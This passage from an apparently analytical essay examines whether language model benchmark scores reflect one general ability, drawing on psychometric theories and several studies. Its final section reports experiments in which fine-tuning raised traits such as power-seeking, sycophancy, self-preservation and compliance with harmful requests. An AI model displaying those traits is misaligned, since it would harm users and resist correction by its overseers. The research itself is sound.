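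Process overlap theory is a modern version of Thomson's idea that specifies what the elements are. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, tests of every kind require some processes of executive attention, such as ignoring distractions, along with processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. No single process is necessary for every question. The theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

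P(correct) = ∏ₗ σ( Σₘ aₗ(Θₗₘ − bₗ) )

Here l runs over the domains that the question involves, and m over the processes it requires in each domain. Θₗₘ is the person's level on a process, bₗ is the difficulty of the question in that domain, aₗ sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is the logistic function. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, where levels are added, but not across domains, where the probabilities of success are multiplied. Someone with a 0.9 chance of managing the verbal part of a question and a 0.5 chance of managing the attention part has a 0.45 chance of getting it right.

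Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 uncorrelated processes, 50 of them for executive attention. A verbal or spatial question required six attention processes on average, and a reasoning question required 14. A standard statistical model with a general factor above three narrower abilities fitted the scores almost perfectly, although the simulation contained no general ability. Language models may have similar bottlenecks. For example, a model that loses track of long instructions could fail questions in many subjects even if it knows the material.

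### Skills that help one another grow

Skills may also correlate because each one helps the others develop. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, and these in turn make the child's memory more efficient. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ (for all j other than i)

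Here xᵢ is the level of skill i and aᵢ its growth rate. The first term describes a skill that grows quickly at first and then levels off at its own limit, Kᵢ. The second adds the help it receives from the other skills, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that skill j gives skill i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each skill ends at its own limit plus the help from the rest.

In the main simulation, 1,000 people each had 16 skills. The skills' limits averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. At equilibrium an average skill x satisfies x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, so it reaches 12, four times its level without help. The skills correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. When Van der Maas and colleagues removed the mutual help and instead gave the limits a correlation of 0.5, to represent a common underlying resource, the results looked almost the same. *Network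 Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports that when all the interactions are equally strong, mutualism implies exactly the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

People differ in this simulation because some have slightly higher limits on average, and the skills improve one another, which spreads the advantage to all of them. Two people may reach the same overall level because of entirely different skills. The same could be true of two language models with equal component scores, if the limits represent how much useful training data each model had for each skill.

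In the simulations, the correlations between skills stayed mostly positive even when about a fifth of the interactions were harmful, as they might be if skills competed for space in a network. Strong help within four groups of skills and weaker help between them produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them. A skill that strongly influenced all the others had the highest loading, but so did a skill that all the others strongly influenced. A benchmark with a high loading may therefore be a poor training target for a developer who wants improvement to spread to other skills.

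Mutualism predicts that skills are uncorrelated at first and become correlated as they develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor grew only slightly stronger up to about age ten, and differences in the number of subtests may explain most or all of the increase, so the study did not confirm the theory. But in the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, the general factor reached full strength before the average skill level had risen much, so children aged 2.5 may already be too old for the test. Researchers could test the prediction in language models by training many small ones and comparing the correlations between their skills at successive checkpoints, starting very early in training.

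### Investment in every skill at once

As with the unconnected habits in the discussion of alignment scores, skills that developers have to improve one by one will still correlate if some developers spend more on all of them. If overall investment I accounts for 80% of the variance in each standardised score and independent skill differences sᵢ account for 20%, then

zᵢ = √0.8 · I + √0.2 · sᵢ

Any two tests correlate at 0.8, and with eight tests the first component accounts for 0.8 + 0.2/8 = 82.5% of the variance. This is close to the 79.4% that Zhu found for twelve benchmarks.

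The equation has the same form as Spearman's, with I in place of g. No analysis of the score matrix can tell the two explanations apart, because they differ only in that g is a property of the model and I is a property of its developer. If I is the common cause, a developer who stopped paying for one skill would see that skill fall behind while the others kept improving.

Developers have good reason to invest so broadly, since customers want one product that does many things. Krakauer also points out that companies optimise their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. Krakauer suggests that overlapping training data could produce correlations without a shared mechanism. This would require the models to differ in how much they learn from the data.

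### Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares broad investment and a single ability as explanations, using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covered benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several levels of reasoning effort, only the best result counted. Epoch AI replaced each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, then ran a principal component analysis.

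The first component captured about half the variance, and its published weights are all positive. Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of the total weight. Their weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI calls this component "general capability".

Half of the variance is a smaller share than in most of the analyses of capability scores described earlier. If the columns were standardised, the average correlation between benchmarks cannot have been much above 0.5, whereas Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73. The two analyses used different sets of benchmarks, and only one filled in missing scores.

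The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the later ones were consistent with noise. The second component has positive weights on tests of agents, including The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which involves operating a computer. It has negative weights on VideoMME (−0.35), which tests video understanding, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The analyst first read it as a mixture of skill at agent tasks and weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics, but a colleague said, "it's Claude".

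The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, so the component could just as well have been named after them. They included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the component reflects a developer's priorities more than capability. The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may have strengthened this pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, their scores will fill its gaps and make the family look more uniform.

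Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain why one dimension dominates, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take different work to improve, and developers do all of this work because customers want it.

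AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks, which fits the deep world.

Epoch AI treats the second component as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agent tasks, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This pattern counts against the strict version of the deep world, in which all models would differ along one line. It is weaker evidence against a single ability combined with some separate skills. Thomson's theory is also consistent with the pattern, because a developer may strengthen mainly the elements that agent tasks require. Mutualism is consistent with it too if skills help each other unevenly.

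Epoch AI suggests that developers' spending may be stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised data, including simulated industry-specific tasks that models practise by trial and error. This spending would make less sense if one ability improved everything, though Epoch AI acknowledges that training on these tasks might still transfer widely. In a contingent world, capabilities could keep improving across the board only while developers could afford to work on each one.

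### Observations that would separate the causes

The explanations make different predictions about a single model even when they imply the same correlations between models. The first row of the table applies to tests that correlate at about 0.5. The figures for overlapping elements and mutual growth come from the equations above, using p = 0.5 for overlapping elements and 16 skills that help one another at a strength of 0.05 for mutual growth.

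| Observation | Single ability | Overlapping elements | Mutual growth | Broad investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on another test when training raises one test by 1 standard deviation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Effect of removing the part of a finished network behind one skill | All scores fall | Scores fall on tests that share its elements | Only that skill suffers | Only that skill suffers |
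| Correlations between very narrow tests | Persist | Approach zero | Persist | Persist |
| Correlation of a new test with the first component, if no developer has worked on its skill | High | Depends on shared elements | Depends on links to other skills | Near zero |

The figures in the first row depend on how the training works. Under a single ability, the gain is 1 only if training raises that ability, because practice on one test could improve only the skill specific to that test. The 0.5 holds if training strengthens equally all the elements that the first test requires, half of which the second test also requires. The 0.17 holds if training raises one skill's limit and the other skills then have time to benefit. An experimenter who tested the model immediately after training might find no gain and wrongly reject mutualism.

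Removing part of a network could show whether its skills depend on one another now or did so only during development. Jensen and Eysenck objected to Thomson's theory because brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas overlapping elements should make the impairment general. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that mutualism can explain such cases, because two skills may have helped each other grow without sharing any process in adulthood. A narrow impairment in a language model would be evidence against a single ability, but it would fit both mutual growth and broad investment.

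Narrower tests would help separate Thomson's theory from mutualism. In Thomson's theory, tests correlate only because they share elements, so tests that each isolate a different element should not correlate. Under mutualism, the skills themselves are correlated by the end of development, so narrower tests would still correlate. Such tests are difficult to design because even a simple arithmetic question requires a model to read the question and format its answer correctly.

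*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead of their correlations. With one factor and eight tests, the models' expected scores must lie on a straight line in eight-dimensional space. If there are more independent elements than tests, the expected scores can lie anywhere. Language models suit this approach because researchers can repeat tests until little random error remains. But if the scores still scattered around the line after many repetitions, that would rule out only the simplest one-factor model, because a general ability combined with stable skills specific to each test would produce the same scatter.

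To decide between the deep and contingent worlds, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the set of tests available for this comparison.

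The dominant component may have more than one cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that overlapping tests, mutual help and a few especially influential processes probably all contribute to the general factor in people. For language models, this makes an average gain hard to interpret, since a gain of 0.5 on other tests could come from overlapping elements, or from training that partly raises a general ability and partly improves one isolated skill. The gains on individual tests would be more informative. They should follow the loadings if the general ability were responsible, whereas overlapping elements would produce the largest gains on the tests that have most in common with the one used in training.

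## How much comes from model size, release date, family and test preparation

A model's size, release date and ancestry are often public, so researchers can measure how much of the dominant component is associated with them. They usually predict each test score from one of these features, subtract the prediction and analyse what remains.

A simple case shows how far the correlations should fall. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r, and that a feature such as size accounts for a share s of the variance in each test. The feature then contributes s to every correlation. Subtracting its effect leaves a covariance of r − s and a variance of 1 − s, so the remaining correlation is

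(r − s) / (1 − s)

This reaches zero only when s equals r. If r is 0.8 and the feature accounts for half the variance in every test, the tests still correlate at 0.6.

Results for different features can't be added together because the features are correlated. Newer models tend to be larger and trained on more data, so subtracting the effect of release date also removes part of the effect of size.

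### Model size

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the score guessing would give and predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters. Size accounted for 12% of the variance in scores on a logic puzzle about who is lying, but 52% on a task about humorous misspellings of names.

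Subtracting these predictions lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. According to the formula, size therefore accounts for about 31% of the variance in a typical subtask. The largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size contributes to the dominant component, but most of the correlation remains without it. The full contribution of scale is probably larger than 31%, because parameter count doesn't capture the amount of training text, which may differ greatly between models of the same size.

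Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the dominant factor is an illusory stand-in for size. The evidence comes from putting size into the factor model:

z = Λf + ε, with f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each factor, and u is the part of the factors not predicted by size. In an ordinary analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the new model, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

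However, besides adding size to the model, Kearns corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, which turns the S-shaped curves into straight lines. When Kearns fitted the converted scores without a size term, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The conversion therefore explains the disappearance of the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The information criteria favoured including size, but this confirms only that size helps to predict scores.

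A factor that closely follows model size could still be real. Larger networks might have more of some general ability, in which case size would be one of its causes. Adjusting for size would then remove some of that ability from the scores, just as adjusting chess players' results for years of practice would remove much of the skill that practice produced. We can't tell from the size analysis whether larger networks gain one ability or many separate ones.

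Kearns also compared the structured capabilities model with the principal components used in observational scaling laws by hiding one subtask at a time, estimating each language model's capabilities from the other 18, and fitting a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask. The average squared error on the remaining 20% was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. Both had much lower error than size alone, so a language model's results on other subtasks contain a lot of information that its parameter count does not.

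### Release date

Krakauer made a similar adjustment for time, using the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond. Scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

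With the release-date trend removed, the first component explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. All ten correlations among the five benchmarks were still positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an original mean of 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the original eigenvalue of 4.50 with nearly equal weights implies a mean of about 0.87, so the drop was larger than the comparison suggests. A drop from 0.87 to 0.71 implies that release date accounts for a little over half the variance in a typical test.

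A strong component therefore remains even when each model's scores are measured against what was normal at the time. Krakauer regards the positive correlations among models released close together as the strongest evidence against a purely statistical explanation. But models released on the same day can differ in size, budget and training data. Developers often release a large and a small version together, and the large one usually does better on most tests, a difference that adjusting for release date can't remove.

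Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to "real architectural divergence" as companies began to specialise.

Each of these percentages comes from seven models, so the decline could easily be due to chance. The later percentage corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of that size runs from −0.07 to 0.96, which includes the earlier average of 0.89.

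The decline could also be real without any change in how models specialise. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's overall level, with variance V, and a part specific to the test, with variance U. Two tests then correlate at V/(V + U). If the standard deviation of the overall levels shrinks by 45%, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.72, even though the test-specific parts vary as much as before. Some shrinkage is plausible because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving less room between the average and the maximum score.

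Krakauer considers a rotation of the first component the most consequential result. The component's weights on the five benchmarks turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 joined the table, which Krakauer links to the arrival of models that reason at length and use tools. The weights before and after are almost identical, with a congruence of 0.994. The rotation also depends largely on DeepSeek V3, since leaving it out of the final table turns the weights by 5.6 degrees, more than leaving out any other model does.

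### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer also removed the first component itself and correlated the remaining scores between tests. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that the general component hides trade-offs, in which capability on one dimension "comes at the expense of another".

The average would be close to −0.24 without any trade-offs. Because the first component weights the five tests almost equally, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its standardised scores. With K tests, the leftover on test i is

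eᵢ = zᵢ − (z₁ + … + z_K)/K

For every model, these leftovers add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them. If each leftover has variance q and the average covariance is c, then

Kq + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −q/(K − 1)

Dividing by q gives an average correlation of −1/(K − 1). For five tests, that is −0.25. The reported −0.24 differs slightly because the weights and the leftover variances are not exactly equal.

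The same average would appear if every test-specific difference were random noise. A model can't be above its own average on all five tests, even if it has improved on all of them, so a high leftover on one test requires lower leftovers on others.

If the test-specific parts were unrelated, the expected correlation between any two would be −0.25, and with 19 models most correlations would lie between about −0.63 and 0.23. Four fall outside this range. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval at 0.53, while GPQA Diamond correlates at −0.80 with GSM8K and −0.68 with HumanEval. The tests do seem to group somewhat, but this grouping is mostly another form of the second component, which explains about 7% of the variance and did not pass parallel analysis.

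Differences in test difficulty could produce such groups even if the models differed in only one capability. For example, three models might score 27%, 73% and 95% on an easy test and 5%, 27% and 73% on a hard one. Both sets of scores come from the same S-shaped curve, shifted to a higher difficulty for the second test. The middle model scores above average on the easy test and below average on the hard one. A component is a straight line, so removing it leaves the curvature behind, and the middle model appears to specialise in easy questions. The leftover scores on the two tests then correlate negatively. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are good candidates for this effect because one has grade-school questions and the other has graduate-level questions.

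Krakauer proposes testing whether a pattern is real or accidental by checking whether the same benchmarks group together in different periods. If they do, the grouping should reflect "genuine computational dissociations" in the transformer design. On four benchmarks, four of the six leftover correlations had the same sign in both periods. But with four tests, the leftover correlations must average close to −1/3, so most pairs will be negative in both periods. With only eight models in one period and seven in the other, about four of the six signs would match even if the test-specific parts of the scores were unrelated.

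The five-benchmark results are mixed. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.74 in the earlier period and −0.77 in the later one. With seven models, neither value alone is clearly different from −0.25, although their similarity is weak evidence of a stable pattern. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer accepts that this pairing depended on the models available at the time, but still attributes the broader division between reasoning and execution to the models' mechanism.

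Finding the same components year after year doesn't show that a single model has separate abilities. The components could persist because companies keep the same priorities and a grade-school test remains easier than a graduate-level one. To show that abilities are separate within one model, a researcher would have to damage part of its network and find that only some of its scores fall.

### Shared ancestry

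Tables from public leaderboards have far more rows than Krakauer's, but many of the rows are for closely related models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and point out that many are modified copies of a few base models, which developers release for others to build on. Users train a base model further, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing its weights less precisely. Treating these copies as independent makes the results look too precise and biases them towards the most popular families.

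The loss of information can be large. Suppose that a share ρ of the variance in a score lies between base models, and that m models descend from the same base. For estimating an average, those m models are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ and then stops increasing. The leaderboard includes 332 descendants of the base model Qwen2.5-14B. If half the variance lies between base models, the 332 are worth about two independent models.

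Shared architectures may also make the correlations less certain than the sample size suggests. Kearns notes that every correlation in the BIG-Bench Hard data, even the lowest at 0.11, is statistically significant because the sample is so large. The standard error would be about 0.015 if all 4,395 models were independent, but the leaderboard contains only 64 distinct architectures. If the effective number of independent cases were close to 64, the standard error would be about 0.13, and a correlation of 0.11 could easily be chance.

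Hardy and colleagues estimated that differences in difficulty between the six benchmarks account for 43% of the variation in scores, which standardising the columns would remove. Of the rest, about 15% is associated with the contributor, 7% with the architecture and 3% with the type of tuning. "Contributor" reflects who submitted a model, how well they documented it and any unrecorded differences in training, so its share is not the effect of a person or company.

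These shares count only the separate effect of each feature. Including the effects of their combinations better shows how they contribute to a dominant component. Effects that raise or lower a model's scores on all six benchmarks then account for 27% of the total variance, nearly half of what remains after accounting for difficulty. Effects that differ between benchmarks account for 15%. The 27% figure is rough because many combinations of contributor, architecture and tuning contain few models. Still, it shows that groups of models with similar origins differ considerably in their overall level, enough to make all the benchmarks correlate.

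The same study found a general factor that rises steadily with model size. Hardy and colleagues measure steadiness as β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the average slope and τ² is the variance of the slope across settings. This index is 0.53 for raw scores, so the slope's standard deviation is almost as large as its average. For the general factor, the index is 0.97. The two figures cover somewhat different settings, so the comparison is approximate. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05 units, but changes the factors specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard by 0.07 and −0.05. This fits the view that size acts mainly through whatever the benchmarks share, and it counts against Kearns's conclusion that the shared factor vanishes once the analysis accounts for size.

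Models with a chat template, a sign that they were tuned to follow instructions, score 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible "cognitive trade-off" between the two. Their suggestion is a form of the change reading, but the comparison is between models that different people tuned in different ways. The estimate for MuSR also varied considerably across their repeated analyses.

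Adjusting for these influences can change a single model's apparent standing. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the adjusted general factor, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. A high component score may therefore indicate that a model is among the stronger ones, but it doesn't reliably show which model is strongest.

### What varies among descendants of one base model

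*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of ancestry instead of removing it. It treats the base model as a common cause of all of a descendant's capabilities, and further training as an intervention on them. Two tests may then correlate across the leaderboard only because some base models are better at both. The same two tests could be unrelated among the descendants of one base.

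On the whole leaderboard, the first three components explained 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance in scores on six benchmarks. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the descendants of eight popular base models. They measured the distance between the three-dimensional spaces spanned by each group's leading components, with zero meaning that two spaces coincide. The spaces for five of the base models, from the Llama and Qwen series, were nearly the same, with distances of at most 0.03. The spaces for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five.

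Sharing a space is a fairly weak form of agreement. The same three directions are enough to describe the scores, but a different direction could dominate for each base model, so the correlations between tests could differ even among the five base models that agree.

Differences between lineages also affect prediction. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants and estimated them by assuming that a few dimensions underlie the table of scores. Their estimates were more accurate when they used only the other descendants of Qwen2.5-14B than when they used the entire leaderboard, which has thousands of rows.

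Models derived from the same base share one original network, so correlations between their scores come closer to reflecting structure within a single model than correlations across an ordinary leaderboard do. But many people altered that network for their own purposes, and the correlations may also reflect their choices of training data. For example, if people who train a model on mathematics usually add instruction-following examples too, the two scores will rise together even if neither skill helps the other.

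For four of the base models, Jin and colleagues fitted a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics. An arrow in the chain means that improving the earlier capability through training should also improve the later one. To find the direction of the arrows, the method assumes that each independent influence acts directly on only one capability. Training data that mixes instructions and mathematics would violate this assumption. The method tolerates some violation and selects the chain that requires the least. But nobody assigned the training methods at random, so the chain is best treated as a hypothesis to test in experiments on a single model.

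### Preparation for the test

Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leakage, in which the training data contains the test questions themselves. Developers can legitimately include many exam-style questions in the training data, but the resulting model may outscore one trained on fewer such questions. The researchers argue that these differences may explain why one model family seems better than another, and propose training every model on the same relevant data before testing it.

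In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained each model on up to 50,000 examples, going through the set five times and using a method that adjusts only a small number of weights. They tried three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

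Equal preparation made the benchmarks agree much more. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% when Zhang and colleagues used only the Qwen models.

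Test preparation could have made the component larger or smaller. If developers prepare for different tests, their models will have different strengths, which weakens the correlations. If some developers prepare for every test and others for none, the correlations will be stronger, as in the investment model. If this broad preparation had been the main source of the component, giving every model the same preparation should have made the component smaller. It grew instead, so for these models, preparing for different tests seems to weaken the correlations more than broad preparation strengthens them.

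Other kinds of broad investment remain possible explanations. Brief additional training can't make up for large differences in the original training, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores on the first component still rose with pre-training compute. Their models range from 70 million parameters to 200 times that number, so removing differences in preparation should leave size as the main difference between them. The even higher figure for Qwen fits this explanation, because models in one family are trained more similarly and differ mainly in size and generation.

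The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. This kind of training therefore tends to improve scores on the 24 that remained.

They interpret the results as evidence of "inherent model potential", dominated by a single factor. To check that the extra training had not created the agreement, they measured each model's perplexity (lower means better text prediction) on texts from 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before the extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. The common ranking therefore reflects something that already differed between the base models. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, but instruction tuning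 often makes models worse at predicting text.

This is good evidence of a lasting difference between base models, but it doesn't show that the difference has a single cause. More pre-training compute could improve text prediction and also help a model learn many unrelated tasks faster. "Potential" also depends on the training method, and longer or more thorough training might produce a different ranking.

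Unlike a row in an ordinary score matrix, each row of the table combines scores from 24 separately trained copies of a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of each of the 61 models for each of the 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy only on the benchmark it had trained for. In the row for Llama-3-8B, for example, the mathematics score comes from a copy trained on mathematics and the medical score from another trained on medical questions. The row therefore describes how well the original model responds to 24 courses of training.

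A correlation between the mathematics and medicine columns means that models that learn one subject well also tend to learn the other well. The copy trained on mathematics may have become better or worse at medicine, but nobody gave it the medical test. Testing all 1,464 copies on all 24 benchmarks would take 35,136 evaluations and would show which scores rise or fall together when a single model changes.

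## What moves together when one model is changed

A table of this kind exists for propensities. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one propensity of a model at a time and tested the altered model on all the others. Their results bear directly on the change reading.

### Raising one propensity at a time

The experiment covered 24 propensities, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues raised them in four ways. The first was a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, and the second was a prompt containing eight examples of it. The third was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce 50 example answers. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its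 own answers and received a higher reward the more of the trait a judge found in them.

The three models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Of 240 runs, 216 raised the targeted trait enough to count. Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so the study can't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted these scores to log-odds and divided them by the trait's standard deviation across individual prompts. The shifts below are in these units.

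The untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. This figure ignores direction, so it includes random error and movements opposite to those expected. For example, fine-tuning on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, averaged over the three models. It also lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

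Petrova and Burden suggested that training on one good property may transfer to others. Training on cooperation did change other traits, but much of the change was harmful. Fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for the user or care for animals in either of the two instruction-tuned models, so the runs provide little evidence about whether training on them affects other traits.

Many of the effects were also one-sided. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. A correlation is the same in both directions, so no component can represent such a difference. Across all pairs of traits, a forecast that assumed equal effects in both directions had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the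 actual effects of fine-tuning and 0.56 with those of reinforcement learning.

The side effects of raising a trait also depended on the method. The effects of fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning and 0.58 with those of system prompts. Their correlation with the effects of examples in the prompt was 0.67 in the base model and 0.16 in its instruction-tuned version. This is evidence against a trait being a single quantity inside the model, because raising such a quantity should affect the other traits in the same way whatever the method.

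The best predictor of fine-tuning's side effects in one model was the side effects of the same fine-tuning in the other two, with a correlation of 0.71. The models may react alike because they share some structure, but they also learned from the same example answers, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted. Hunter and colleagues scored these answers on the other traits and replaced questions that mixed several traits, but they acknowledge that ordinary text always contains hints of more than one.

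In an additional experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers by other models, without targeting any trait. Llama's traits shifted towards those of the model that had written the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. For a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. Training that targets one trait can therefore change another because the training text displays both, even if nothing inside the model connects them.

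They also tried to forecast the side effects from correlations between traits in people, using differences between people to predict change within one model. Claude Opus 5.5 used published findings about human personality to predict the effect for every pair of traits. These predictions correlated at 0.32 with the actual effects of fine-tuning, and at 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence. Correlations between language models on the same 24 traits would test the change reading more directly, but estimating them would take many more than three models.

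### Drift towards the base model

Some traits moved in the same direction whichever trait the fine-tuning targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits on average raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. A forecast based on drift alone, ignoring the targeted trait, correlated at 0.58 with the side effects of fine-tuning. It was as good as the forecast made by using a system prompt to request that trait.

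Drift probably accounts for part of the harm from cooperation training. In one of the three models, an average run raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, so a rise of 0.84 after cooperation training is less surprising. Care for the user fell by 0.52, which is less than Qwen3.5-9B's average drift on that trait.

Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, or 0.72 after adjusting for regression to the mean. Fine-tuning apparently undid some of the character that Alibaba's post-training had given the model. Training on examples designed to show no particular trait moved the three traits above in the same directions, but much less. For example, care for the user fell by 0.34 instead of 0.99.

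Drift alone could produce a principal component. If several altered versions of one model had each lost a different share of their later training, all the traits instilled by that training would correlate across the versions, and the leading component would mostly measure how much of the training had survived.

### Three factors among altered versions of one model

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis within each model. The rows were the successfully altered versions of that model, 73 to 89 per model, and the columns were the 19 traits closest to concepts from human psychology. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron. They kept three for each model, which accounted for about half the variance.

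- *Narcissism, claims of superintelligence and risk affinity.* Power-seeking (0.81) and sycophancy (0.73) also loaded on this factor.
- *Agreeableness and care for the user, against punitiveness.* Agreeableness loaded at 0.88 and punitiveness at −0.68. Spitefulness and neuroticism had weaker negative loadings.
- *Honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.* These three traits had loadings between 0.75 and 0.92.

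Self-preservation did not belong to any of them, since its largest average loading was −0.07.

Each model's factors closely matched the average of the other two models' factors, with a congruence of at least 0.92, while shuffled data seldom exceeded 0.58. The match is strong, but two of the models are versions of each other and all three learned from the same examples. The factors also depend on pooling the four methods. On their own, the runs that raised a trait by fine-tuning, 14 to 18 per model, support only one or two factors, partly because a second or third factor is hard to detect in so few runs.

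Petrova and Burden found one general alignment factor in 24 different models, but their analysis differs too much from that of Hunter and colleagues to conclude that alignment has one dimension between models and three within a model. Petrova and Burden mostly measured behaviours related to safety under pressure, while Hunter and colleagues mostly measured personality-like traits.

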